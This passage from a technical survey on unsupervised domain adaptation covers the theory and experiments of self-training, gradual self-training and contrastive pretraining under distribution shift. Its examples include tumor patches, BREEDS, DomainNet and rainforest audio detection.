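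Any information the teacher lacks must come from the target inputs and from restrictions on the student. Suppose augmentations link 100 tumor patches, so that a student whose predictions don't change under augmentation must give them all the same label. The teacher labels 80 of them "tumor" and 20 "normal". The student matches the most pseudo-labels by predicting "tumor" for all 100, which corrects the teacher's 20 mistakes. The new information is that the patches belong to the same class. But if the teacher had labeled only 40 correctly, the same process would have made all 100 wrong.

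Restrictions also explain why researchers disagree about soft labels. Noisy Student works with soft or hard labels, since the noise stops the student from copying the teacher. Weill and Wang insist on soft labels because they use pseudo-labels only to compare candidate models by their predicted probabilities, and rounding a 70% chance up to a certainty would bias that comparison.

### The expansion theory

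Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this majority vote into a theorem. For an input x, let B(x) be the set of all inputs within a small distance of some augmentation of x. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap, and N(V) is the set of all neighbors of inputs in V. P_i is the distribution of target inputs in class i. The theorem has three premises:

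- **Mostly correct labels.** Let ā be the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the worst class. Then ā < 1/3.
- **Expansion.** Every set V that makes up at most ā of a class has a much larger neighborhood within that class: P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(c̄ P_i(V), 1), with c̄ > 3.
- **Separation.** For at most a small share μ of inputs, B(x) contains an input with a different true label from x.

Let c be the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā. If the student minimizes a particular weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency within the sets B(x), then

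err(student) ≤ [2/(c − 1)] err(teacher) + [2c/(c − 1)] μ

For example, if 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, c̄ = 6, and μ = 0.5%, the student's error is at most 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. If c falls to 3, the factor multiplying the pseudo-label error rises to 1, and the bound no longer guarantees that the student improves on the pseudo-labels.

The argument is short when μ = 0 and the student is perfectly consistent. Let V be the inputs that teacher and student both get wrong. The neighbors of V within its own classes have total probability at least c·P(V), and of that, the teacher mislabeled at most err(teacher). If P(V) were greater than err(teacher)/(c − 1), the correctly labeled neighbors would have more total probability than V. A consistent student gives those neighbors the same wrong labels as V, so it would contradict more pseudo-labels than a perfect classifier and could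 not be the minimizer. So P(V) is at most err(teacher)/(c − 1). The same argument gives the same limit for the student's new mistakes, which explains the factor of 2.

The theorem's requirement that labels be mostly correct rules out all four *BREEDS* tasks. The source-only ResNet-50 got at least 37.5% of target images wrong on each task, so at least one class in each had more than a third of its labels wrong. Self-training can still help on these tasks, but the theorem cannot explain why.

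The expansion assumption rules out classes made of isolated groups. If the teacher labels every papillon a cat, and no augmentation links papillons to other dogs, the papillons have no correctly labeled neighbors whose labels could correct the error. The separation assumption rules out classes that blend into each other. It also rules out augmentations that change the label, such as turning a 6 upside down, which makes it a neighbor of the 9s.

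Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from a generative network because they could search all its possible outputs. They found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, but the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much farther away. Training images are therefore rarely neighbors, and the classifier has to extend labels across the gaps between them. The paper's finite-sample results show that this is possible if a network can separate the classes by a wide margin. It is not known whether tissue patches expand in the same way as generated photos.

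They also prove that if expansion holds for every set up to half of a class, consistency alone can recover the classes, and pseudo-labels are needed only to name them. Other analyses also depend on a good initial classifier. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a result for linear models in which self-training converges to the true classifier under assumptions about the initial classifier and the amount of unlabeled data.

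### Spreading labels from source to target

The requirement that most target labels start out correct may not hold under distribution shift, because the teacher may be badly wrong. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by also using the source inputs.

They divide the data into groups, each with a source part S_i, a target part T_i and a single true label. A group of dogs might consist of poodles eating dog food in the source and Labradors eating meat in the target. The teacher only has to be right on the source part, where the correct class must beat every other class by a margin γ. It may be wrong on every target input. The student then matches the teacher on source inputs, subject to its predictions being consistent on both source and target inputs, except for a share μ. If each combined group expands by a factor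 c > 1, and no group is more than r times as common in the target as in the source, then

err_q(student) ≤ max[(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3] · 8rμ/γ

With c = 2, r = 2, γ = 0.8 and an inconsistency rate μ of 0.1%, the bound is 6%. With μ = 1% it is 60%, so the guarantee is useful only when μ is extremely low.

According to this theory, solving the earlier puzzle of the hospital with dark and pale patches requires links between source and target patches of the same class. If the dark target patches are linked to tumor patches in the source, a consistent student labels them "tumor". But if a change of stain makes tumor patches at the new hospital resemble normal patches at the old one, the student learns the wrong label.

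Cai and colleagues tested FixMatch on the *BREEDS* task Entity-30:

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 91.9 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 92.8 | 61.0 |
| MDD, another alignment method | 92.7 | 64.0 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 | 72.6 |

All four models started from SwAV, a representation learned without labels by clustering images and making augmented versions of the same image agree. Cai and colleagues chose it because the source and target subclasses do not overlap as raw images and need a representation that brings them together. So the 16-point gain over source-only training is what self-training adds when the representation is already suitable. Self-training added less when the domains differed mainly in style. Fine-tuning MDD models with FixMatch raised average accuracy from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31 (the office objects from the CORAL experiments) and from 68.0%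 to 69.6% on Office-Home.

### Gradual shift

Sometimes the source and target are linked only through a third set of unlabeled inputs. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. These inputs often come from the period between the collection of the source and target data. For example, a hospital whose slides look very different after ten years has probably also kept slides from the years between.

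Suppose each input is a single number. In the source data, negative inputs form a narrow cluster at −1 and positive inputs a narrow cluster at +1, so a classifier trained on them puts its threshold at 0. In the target data, the clusters have moved to 0.5 and 2.5. The old threshold gives both clusters the pseudo-label "positive", so a student trained on these pseudo-labels labels everything positive. Its accuracy is 50%, and repeating the process cannot improve it.

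Now suppose the clusters moved in three steps of 0.5, with unlabeled data from each step. The classifier labels the new data with its old threshold, then retrains and puts the new threshold midway between the two groups:

| Step | Negative cluster | Positive cluster | Threshold used for labeling | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 | 1 | true labels | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
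| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every pseudo-label is correct, even though direct self-training failed on the same final clusters. This works as long as each step is shorter than 1, the distance from a cluster to the threshold.

Retraining must also move the threshold to the middle of the gap between the clusters. At step 1, a threshold of 0 still fits every pseudo-label, so training that doesn't favor a wide margin could leave it there. By step 3, that threshold would misclassify the whole negative cluster.

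*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the procedure as h_t = argmin Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)), where the sum is over the unlabeled inputs from step t and the minimum is over classifiers f. Kumar and colleagues analyze it for linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most R, which corresponds to a margin of 1/R. They assume that the class proportions stay fixed and that no input moves farther than ρ in one step, with ρ < 1/R. They measure error with the ramp loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction outside the margin and 1 for any wrong prediction. If the initial loss is α₀ and unlabeled data are unlimited, the loss after T steps is at most

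β^(T+1) α₀, where β = 2/(1 − ρR)

In the example, R = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so β = 4. A classifier that starts with zero loss stays at zero, but if it starts with a loss of 0.1%, the bound after three steps is 256 × 0.1%, or about 26%. Taking smaller steps lowers β toward 2 but requires more of them. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does double about every two steps until it reaches 50%, so this growth is not just a weakness of the proof.

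Kumar and colleagues prove that this growth does not occur for an idealized version of the method with unlimited unlabeled data if each class has a spherical Gaussian distribution, the shift at each step is small compared with the separation between classes, and the first classifier is nearly optimal. Under these conditions, the method ends with the best classifier for the target, however many steps it takes.

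Their experiments used simulated Gaussian data, rotated MNIST digits, and Portraits, a dataset of American high school yearbook photos labeled by gender. The MNIST digits were rotated by up to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. For Portraits, the source was 2,000 photos from 1905 to 1935 and the target was 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabeled photos in between.

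| Method | Gaussian | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The pooled method used the same unlabeled data but scored lower, so the order of the data matters. The gain was smaller on Portraits, the only dataset with a natural shift. The source model scored about 98% on held-out photos from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered a little over a third of the drop in accuracy.

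Regularization was essential, as the threshold example suggests. In a separate run on rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with dropout and batch normalization during self-training and 45.8% without them. Using soft labels gave 44.1%. More data did not make up for a lack of regularization. With 20,000 images per step, accuracy was 87.4% with regularization and 55.1% without it.

The inputs also have to change gradually. Kumar and colleagues tried intermediate datasets that mixed upright digits with a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, about the same as training on the target alone. The method therefore suits a scanner whose colors drift slightly every month better than a hospital that replaces its scanners one at a time. In the hospital, every patch comes from either an old machine or a new one, and only the proportions change.

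### Confident errors and vanishing classes

A confidence threshold removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident ones that are wrong. Suppose a new dye makes the model classify some normal patches as tumor with 99% confidence. These predictions pass a threshold of 0.95, so the student learns to label the patches as tumor, and in the next round it labels similar patches the same way with even more confidence. Researchers call this confirmation bias. They can't detect it from the training loss, which falls throughout.

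Self-training can increase a classifier's loss even without a distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues show that one round on data from the source distribution can double the loss, although the loss grows at most linearly with the number of rounds.

Self-training can succeed or fail depending on which examples are labeled at the start. Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labeled image per class, keeping the unlabeled data the same. Median accuracy was 78% when the labeled images were the most typical of their class, but 10%, no better than guessing, when they were the most unusual.

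Rare classes can also disappear from the pseudo-labels. Suppose 10% of target inputs belong to a rare class, and the teacher makes confident predictions for 20% of those inputs and 80% of the others. Even if every confident prediction is correct, the rare class makes up only 2.7% of the pseudo-labels (0.02 out of 0.74). The student trains on fewer examples of the class and becomes less confident about it, so the class's share may shrink further in the next round.

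Ordinary self-training had a similar problem with lesion size in the cancer scans that Liu and colleagues studied. It kept the most confident half of the detections and tended to predict fewer and larger lesions, as in the source data, because a single cutoff favors large lesions with high contrast. Their correction gives each size range its own quota, so it ranks small lesions only against other small lesions. It also caps the number of pseudo-labels per patient, which keeps a few scans full of false alarms from supplying most of the labels. The cap starts at 10% of the estimated number of lesions and rises to 80% over 200 rounds, so most labels are added after the detector has had time to improve.

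In Noisy Student, Xie and colleagues balanced the classes more crudely, keeping at most 130,000 unlabeled images per class and duplicating images in classes that had fewer. FixMatch can add "distribution alignment", which pushes the predicted class proportions toward those of the labeled data. With 400 labeled images on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this lowered FixMatch's error rate from about 49% to 40%. Both methods assume the developer knows the right class proportions. Under label shift, matching the source proportions would introduce errors, a problem that the two-part correction in *RLSbench* addresses.

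### When self-training removes a spurious feature

Self-training can reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature such as stain color, even though the pseudo-labels come from the classifier itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* for a linear classifier with score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ holds the useful features and x₂ the spurious ones. In the target data, x₂ is Gaussian and unrelated to the label. Training minimizes the average of e^(−|score|) with the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) held fixed, which they show is equivalent to updating the pseudo-labels after every training step.

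In the target data, the spurious features only add random noise to the score. Suppose the useful features give a score of 2 and the spurious ones add or subtract 1 with equal probability. The average loss is then (e⁻¹ + e⁻³)/2 ≈ 0.21, compared with e⁻² ≈ 0.14 without the noise, so training reduces w₂. But if the useful features give a score of 0, the noise lowers the loss from 1 to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and training increases w₂. Training therefore shrinks the spurious weights on inputs that the useful features classify clearly and increases them on ambiguous inputs.

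The theorem makes sure that the clear cases win. It requires:

- a starting classifier that is already fairly accurate on the target and does not rely too heavily on x₂
- useful features that form well-separated clusters, each with a single smooth peak

Under these conditions, w₂ shrinks to nearly zero. The smoothness matters because inputs with extremely confident predictions have almost no effect on training. If most inputs are like that and a few are ambiguous, the ambiguous ones determine the direction of training, and w₂ grows even though the average loss is small.

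A classifier that uses only color, like the one in the earlier stain example, doesn't meet the requirement for a decent start. It ignores cell shape, so self-training would strengthen its use of color. Purple and pink stains also form two clusters, unlike the single Gaussian cloud in the theorem, and without labels those clusters can look just like classes.

Chen and colleagues found that self-training can either raise or lower a neural network's accuracy on the target. They colored MNIST digits so that color matched the class with a fixed probability in the source and was unrelated to it in the target. When the probability was 95%, self-training raised the source model's target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When it was 97%, self-training lowered the accuracy from 72% to 67%.

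In another test, a network learned to predict gender from celebrity photos in which hair color matched gender perfectly. On photos without that link, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, and most of the corrected mistakes had been due to hair color. On a two-class version of the colored digits, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 predictions but made 86 correct ones wrong.

### An application to animal sounds

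Rainforest recordings are plentiful, but experts need a long time to mark every animal call. In *MAST*, Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to draw boxes around animal sounds on spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a recording over time. Their labeled data consisted of 24 hours of audio recorded on a single day at one site in Indonesian Borneo. They also used about 662 hours of unlabeled rainforest audio, first to pretrain the network and then for self-training.

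Each round of self-training has two stages. The detector first trains on its confident pseudo-labels, which cover many more background conditions, and then on the expert labels again to correct its drift. Performance is measured by F1, which combines the share of sounds found with the share of detections that are correct:

| Rainforest detector | F1, same site and day | F1, new site |
|---|---|---|
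| Before self-training | 0.792 | 0.447 |
| After one round | 0.676 | 0.544 |
| After two rounds | 0.734 | 0.572 |

The detector improved at the new site by finding more sounds. Recall rose from 32% to 48%, while precision fell from 76% to 70%. The detector also became worse in the conditions it was originally trained on, which is reasonable to accept for a survey of new sites but not if most recordings will come from the old site. Self-training does not always cause this loss. On a second dataset of Spanish bird recordings, F1 improved both at the original sites (0.740 to 0.771) and at a new one (0.568 to 0.643).

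Xu and colleagues conclude that the two stages are essential, because training on expert labels and pseudo-labels together gave an F1 of only 0.259 at the new rainforest site, compared with 0.544 for one round of two-stage training. Their mean average precision results suggest a milder conclusion. This metric, which does not depend on a single confidence cutoff, was 0.389 for the combined training and 0.386 for the two-stage version, both well above the 0.257 before self-training. The combined detector ranked sounds just as well, but it produced far too many false alarms at the cutoff Xu and colleagues had tuned on recordings from the original site.

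## Contrastive pretraining on source and target inputs

Contrastive pretraining uses no labels to learn a representation that brings the source and target subclasses closer together. Cai and colleagues started from such a representation when they used FixMatch on Entity-30, but contrastive pretraining can raise target accuracy even without self-training. Unlike DANN and CORAL, it does not penalize features that reveal the domain.

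The method has two stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The developer pools the unlabeled source and target inputs and trains an encoder φ on them. Training moves the features of two augmentations of the same input together and those of different inputs apart.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The developer adds a classification layer and trains it on the labeled source data. The encoder can stay fixed, which makes the new layer a linear probe, or it can keep training along with the new layer.

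In the tumor example, pretraining uses patches from the old hospitals and the new one, and fine-tuning uses only the old hospitals' labels. Neither stage requires knowing which hospital a patch came from.

### SimCLR and SwAV

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two augmented versions of each image in a batch. The network is trained to identify each version's partner among all the other versions in the batch. The largest batches contain 8,192 images, which gives 16,383 candidates for each version. A small extra network, used only during pretraining, transforms the features before they are compared.

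The augmentations largely determine what the encoder learns. With only one type of augmentation, the network could match views of the same image almost perfectly, but its features were poor. Chen and colleagues suspect that with cropping alone it matched views by color, since two crops of one photo usually have similar colors. Randomly distorting the colors as well removes that shortcut. Stronger color distortion raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered that of ordinary supervised training from 77.0% to 75.7%.

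*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduces SwAV, which trains a network to predict the code of one augmented version of an image from the features of another, instead of comparing pairs of images directly. The code records which of a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes, the image resembles. SwAV spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes, which prevents the network from giving every image the same code. It also adds several small crops of each image, so the network has to predict the code of a large view from a small piece of it. A linear probe on SwAV's features reached 75.3% on ImageNet, compared with 70.0% for SimCLR and 76.5% for supervised training with the same architecture.

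### Augmentations as links between inputs

Theoretical work mostly uses a simpler objective, the spectral contrastive loss, from HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*:

L(φ) = −2 E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²]

Here x and x⁺ are augmentations of the same input, while x and x′ are augmentations of two independently drawn inputs. The first term decreases as the features of x and x⁺ become more similar. The second pushes the features of x and x′ toward being perpendicular, so the encoder can't minimize the loss by mapping every input to the same point.

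To see what this loss does, imagine a graph in which every possible augmented input is a node. The link between x and x′ has weight S(x, x′), the probability of drawing the two as augmentations of the same input. If there are N nodes and all are equally common, the loss equals a constant plus

N² Σ [S(x, x′) − φ(x)·φ(x′)/N²]²

where the sum is over all pairs. Pretraining therefore fits the similarities between features to the weights of the links. An encoder with only k features usually can't fit every link exactly. The best it can do is to keep the k eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues, which are the k strongest patterns in the links, and drop the others. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing a graph into groups, uses the same eigenvectors.

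Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, applied this idea to distribution shift. They sort the links into four types:

- ρ: same class and same domain
- α: same class, different domain
- β: different class, same domain
- γ: different class and different domain

Their condition for transfer is that ρ is larger than α and β, which are both larger than γ. Augmentations can create all four types. A crop may keep only 8% of an image, and a small patch of fur could belong to a cat or a dog, so cropping can link two classes. Removing the color from a photo can make it resemble a sketch, which links two domains. An augmentation that makes a clock photo look like a butterfly sketch would have to cross both class and domain, so it should be rarer.

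### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose the only inputs are a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. The graph then has four eigenvectors, named constant, domain, class and mixed in the table. The last two rows give their eigenvalues for two sets of relative weights, written in the order ρ/α/β/γ.

| | Constant | Domain | Class | Mixed |
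|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Butterfly sketch | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clock photo | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Butterfly photo | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue | ρ+α+β+γ | ρ−α+β−γ | ρ+α−β−γ | ρ−α−β+γ |
| Weights 10/4/3/1 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Weights 10/1/5/3 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 7 |

The class and mixed directions are identical on sketches and opposite on photos, so a classifier that uses the mixed direction would fit every source label and get every target label wrong.

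With three features, the encoder drops the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, which for the weights 10/4/3/1 is the harmful mixed direction. A classifier trained on the sketches then has to use the class direction, so it labels both photos correctly. The features still separate sketches from photos perfectly. This does no harm because the domain direction has the same value for both sketches, so the classifier can't use it to distinguish them.

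With weights 10/1/5/3, augmentations link the clock photo more strongly to the butterfly sketch (3) than to the clock sketch (1). The encoder now drops the class direction and keeps the mixed one, so the classifier gets both photos wrong. The classifier's source accuracy is 100% in both cases.

A fourth feature would not help. The classifier with the widest margin would then use both directions, and the clock photo's score for "clock" would be proportional to the class eigenvalue minus the mixed eigenvalue. This difference is 2(α − γ), which equals 6 with the first set of weights and −4 with the second.

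### From four inputs to many

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this result for r classes with n inputs per class in each domain. Each pair of inputs is linked at random, with a probability of ρ, α, β or γ depending on its type. If their condition holds, n is large enough and the encoder has r + 1 features, then with high probability the target error of a linear probe trained on the source is at most

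C / [(min{α, β} − γ)² n]

where C depends on the number of classes and the strength of regularization. They also prove that a linear classifier can identify the domain from the same features, so accurate transfer does not require domain-invariant features.

In another construction, contrastive pretraining makes no target errors, while source-only training and DANN can each get a third of the target inputs wrong. Some target inputs can't be reached by augmenting any source input, so source labels alone don't determine the classifier's predictions on them, and DANN can align them with the wrong class. Contrastive pretraining links them to the source through other target inputs.

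The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally common and that all links of one type are equally likely, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is highly stylized. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops both assumptions and the requirement that β exceed γ. It mainly requires α to be sufficiently larger than γ, which agrees with the four-feature calculation above.

The assumption that α > γ and β > γ is also weaker than the one Cai and colleagues made for self-training, which HaoChen and colleagues describe as requiring α > β. For example, with photos and sketches of dogs and cats, contrastive features can transfer from photos to sketches when the task is to tell dogs from cats, and from cats to dogs when the task is to tell photos from sketches. Switching between these tasks swaps class and domain, and therefore α and β, so the stronger assumption can hold for only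 one of them. γ stays the same, so the weaker assumption can explain transfer in both tasks.

The theory also led to a better classifier. Let b_i be the average source feature vector for class i, weighted by how common the class is, and let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the unlabeled data. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value of

φ(x)·Σ^(t−1) b_i

With t = 1, it compares each input with the class averages. A larger t gives more weight to directions in which the features vary more. For the weights 10/4/3/1 and four features, raising t from 1 to 2 reduces the mixed direction's influence relative to the class direction's from 40% to 16%. Too large a t smooths away the differences between α and γ links.

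| Classifier on the same features | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages, t = 1 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Class averages, t = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |

Target accuracy rose by more than 17 points on both datasets without any change to the representation. This method needs no target labels, unlike the last-layer retraining in the *BREEDS* experiments, which also recovered much of the lost accuracy. A poor result from an ordinary linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the representation is poor.

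### Accuracy compared with alignment and self-training

Shen and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with source-only training, DANN and SENTRY, a self-training method. They used SwAV on the first three datasets below and SimCLR on the last, which has two sets of small photos. They ran each of the other methods with its usual augmentations and with the stronger ones from contrastive pretraining, and the table gives the better of the two results.

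| Target accuracy | Source-only | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 shifts | 37.7 | 45.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 75.4 |

Contrastive pretraining was within a point of the best method on DomainNet and Living-17 and was the best on the other two. The large lead on CIFAR-10 overstates its advantage, since an earlier adaptation method, Dirt-T, had reached 75.3%. Augmentation also accounts for some of the benefit. On DomainNet, the stronger augmentations alone raised source-only accuracy by 11 points and DANN's by 7.

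Pretraining can also use unlabeled data from other related domains, and one pretrained encoder can be used for many targets. Adding such data raised accuracy to 51.7% on DomainNet, 82.0% on Living-17 and 65.9% on Entity-30. These scores are not comparable with those of the other methods, which did not have the extra data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison on eight benchmarks in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*. They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without target labels. SwAV beat source-only training on all eight benchmarks and raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 62.4%. FixMatch averaged 57.0%. Much of SwAV's 5.4-point lead over FixMatch came from VisDA, where SwAV scored 63.5% and FixMatch 38.0%. Without VisDA, the average lead is 2.5 points. On FMoW, the one WILDS dataset in the comparison,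 SwAV raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.8%.

Including unlabeled target inputs in pretraining appears to improve accuracy. When Garg and colleagues applied self-training after pretraining on source inputs alone, average accuracy was about 5 points lower than when they applied it after pretraining on both domains. They also show in a simplified model that contrastive features can still depend partly on spurious features.

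### Tests of the theory

According to the theory, features can transfer well without being domain-invariant. On DomainNet, Shen and colleagues found that a classifier could tell two domains apart with 8% error using SwAV's features and 14% using DANN's. At 8% error, the alignment bound allows a target error of 84% or more, so it can't explain why SwAV's features transferred about as well as DANN's. DANN's features were also far from domain-invariant, since 14% is much lower than the 50% expected from guessing.

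The theory also predicts that class and domain occupy different directions in the representation. Linear classifiers for the same class, trained separately on source and target features, had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The similarity between class and domain classifiers was below 0.02. The similarity between source and target classifiers is more informative, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

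To estimate the strength of the links, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish augmented images from two groups, such as clock photos and clock sketches. The more errors it made, the more strongly they took the groups to be linked. Their condition on α, β and γ held on both Living-17 and DomainNet. They then fitted this formula to the 12 DomainNet shifts:

target accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 × (β/γ)^2.7

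To adjust for the difficulty of each target, they measured accuracy as the improvement over the worst source for that target. The fit had an R² of 0.78. The same type of formula fitted two other contrastive methods (R² of 0.79 and 0.60) better than source-only training and the other adaptation methods, which averaged 0.21. This suggests that the ratios reflect something specific to contrastive pretraining, not just how similar two domains are. Still, 12 shifts are few for a formula with two fitted exponents, and four of the 12 serve as the baselines for the others.

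A more direct test on Living-17 varied how strongly the pretraining images linked the two domains. Pretraining used only the images whose domain a domain classifier identified most confidently, which should link the domains least. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size, and also lower than with the images the classifier found hardest. This held for all five subset sizes, which is good evidence that links between domains contribute to transfer.

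A developer can't check the condition before deployment, however. Estimating α, β and γ requires knowing the classes of target images.

### When pretraining misses the shift

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) found that pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on one task and have almost no effect on another. On the tumor task, it raised accuracy at the new hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%, but on iWildCam, it raised macro F1 at new cameras only from 30.4 to 31.2, which is within the margin of error.

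The difference is plausible given what the augmentations do. Random color changes resemble a change of stain, but cropping and recoloring a photo from a savannah doesn't make it look like one from a rainforest. Qu and Xie also estimated the links:

| Dataset | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Tumor patches | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

They attribute the failure on iWildCam to γ being larger than β, which violates the condition from Shen and colleagues. This explanation is weak because the difference is only 0.005, and the later theory from HaoChen and colleagues doesn't require β to exceed γ. The ratio α/γ, which had by far the larger exponent in the DomainNet formula, is also higher on iWildCam (1.5) than on the tumor patches (1.1). A simpler possible explanation is that the iWildCam encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, while the tumor encoder was pretrained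 on unlabeled tissue patches from the benchmark. The iWildCam result therefore doesn't show what pretraining on the target cameras' photos would have achieved.

### Connect Later

Qu and Xie propose keeping the generic augmentations for pretraining and adding targeted augmentations, designed for the particular shift, during fine-tuning. The developer identifies a property that differs between the domains, estimates its distribution in the target, and changes source inputs to match. They tried this on four tasks:

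- **Animals at new cameras.** The augmentation cuts the animal out of a photo and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species.
- **Tumors at a new hospital.** The augmentation randomly changes the stain colors.
- **Type of astronomical object.** The labeled objects are mostly near and bright, while the target objects are often distant and faint. The augmentation simulates moving an object farther away by stretching its brightness measurements in time and wavelength, dimming them and adding noise.
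- **Redshift of an object.** Redshift is a measure of distance, and this task uses the same data and augmentation as the previous one.

| Target performance | iWildCam, macro F1 | Tumor, accuracy | Object type, accuracy | Redshift, error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 0.320 |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 | 0.277 |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 | 0.286 |
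| Both (Connect Later) | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 0.247 |

Combining pretraining with targeted augmentation did best on all four tasks, but how much each part contributed varied by task. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the additional 0.8 points from pretraining were within the margin of error. On the tumor task, either part alone recovered most of the lost accuracy. For object types, each part alone added between 6 and 7 points, and the two together added almost 19.

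Qu and Xie give a small example in which combining contrastive pretraining with targeted augmentation can help more than the sum of their separate gains. In pretraining, generic augmentations link the target inputs to one another but link the source classes to the wrong target classes. Targeted augmentation corrects the links from the source but reaches only some of the target inputs. When the two are combined, targeted augmentation carries the correct labels to those inputs, and the pretrained features extend them to the rest.

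The main drawback of targeted augmentations is that developers can't design them without knowing what the shift is. For example, a hospital has to know that its new scanner changes colors before it can imitate the change. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds also requires a way to separate the animal from the scene and a record of which species each camera has photographed. For the two WILDS tasks, Qu and Xie used labeled data from other shifted domains to choose their settings.

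### Data without obvious augmentations

SimCLR and SwAV use augmentations that suit photos, but other types of data often lack an equivalent. Deleting the word "not" from a product review can reverse its label, and it isn't clear what cropping a row of blood test results would mean.

Masked autoencoding is an alternative to contrastive learning that hides part of each input and trains the network to fill it in. Qu and Xie used it for both astronomy tasks, masking 60% of each object's measurements. They cite a proof that it also draws together the features of different masked versions of an input. The denoising autoencoder that helped Ganin and colleagues classify product reviews worked on a similar principle.

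Masking still requires a choice of strength. The astronomy results were best at 60%, and masking 90% was no better than weaker masking. Qu and Xie suspect that very strong masking links inputs of different classes as well as inputs of the same class. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the opposite risk, that weak augmentations may leave the inputs of a class in disconnected groups. Its guarantees require augmentations strong enough to connect all the inputs within each class.

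### Theory and tests from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers relax the assumptions behind the theory. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) studies when the graph's eigenvectors reveal the clusters in the data and when a neural network can approximate them. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives guarantees for classes that have moved by a limited amount since pretraining, and for new classes. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) uses stronger links within each class as a practical goal for domain generalization, but notes that the underlying theory's assumptions are unrealistic for real data.

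*Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Picard and colleagues, 2026) used domain labels during contrastive pretraining to make the features less dependent on the domain. This improved accuracy on unseen domains in a variant of MNIST. The improvement is consistent with the result that invariance is unnecessary, since removing domain information can still help when that information is misleading.

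Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, added a DANN-style domain classifier to contrastive pretraining. Given enough unlabeled data, their error bound shrinks with the number of labeled source examples m at a rate that depends on the number of features d and not on the number of pixels p. But for functions of smoothness β, "enough" means at least

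m^[2(β + p + d + 2)/(2β + d)]

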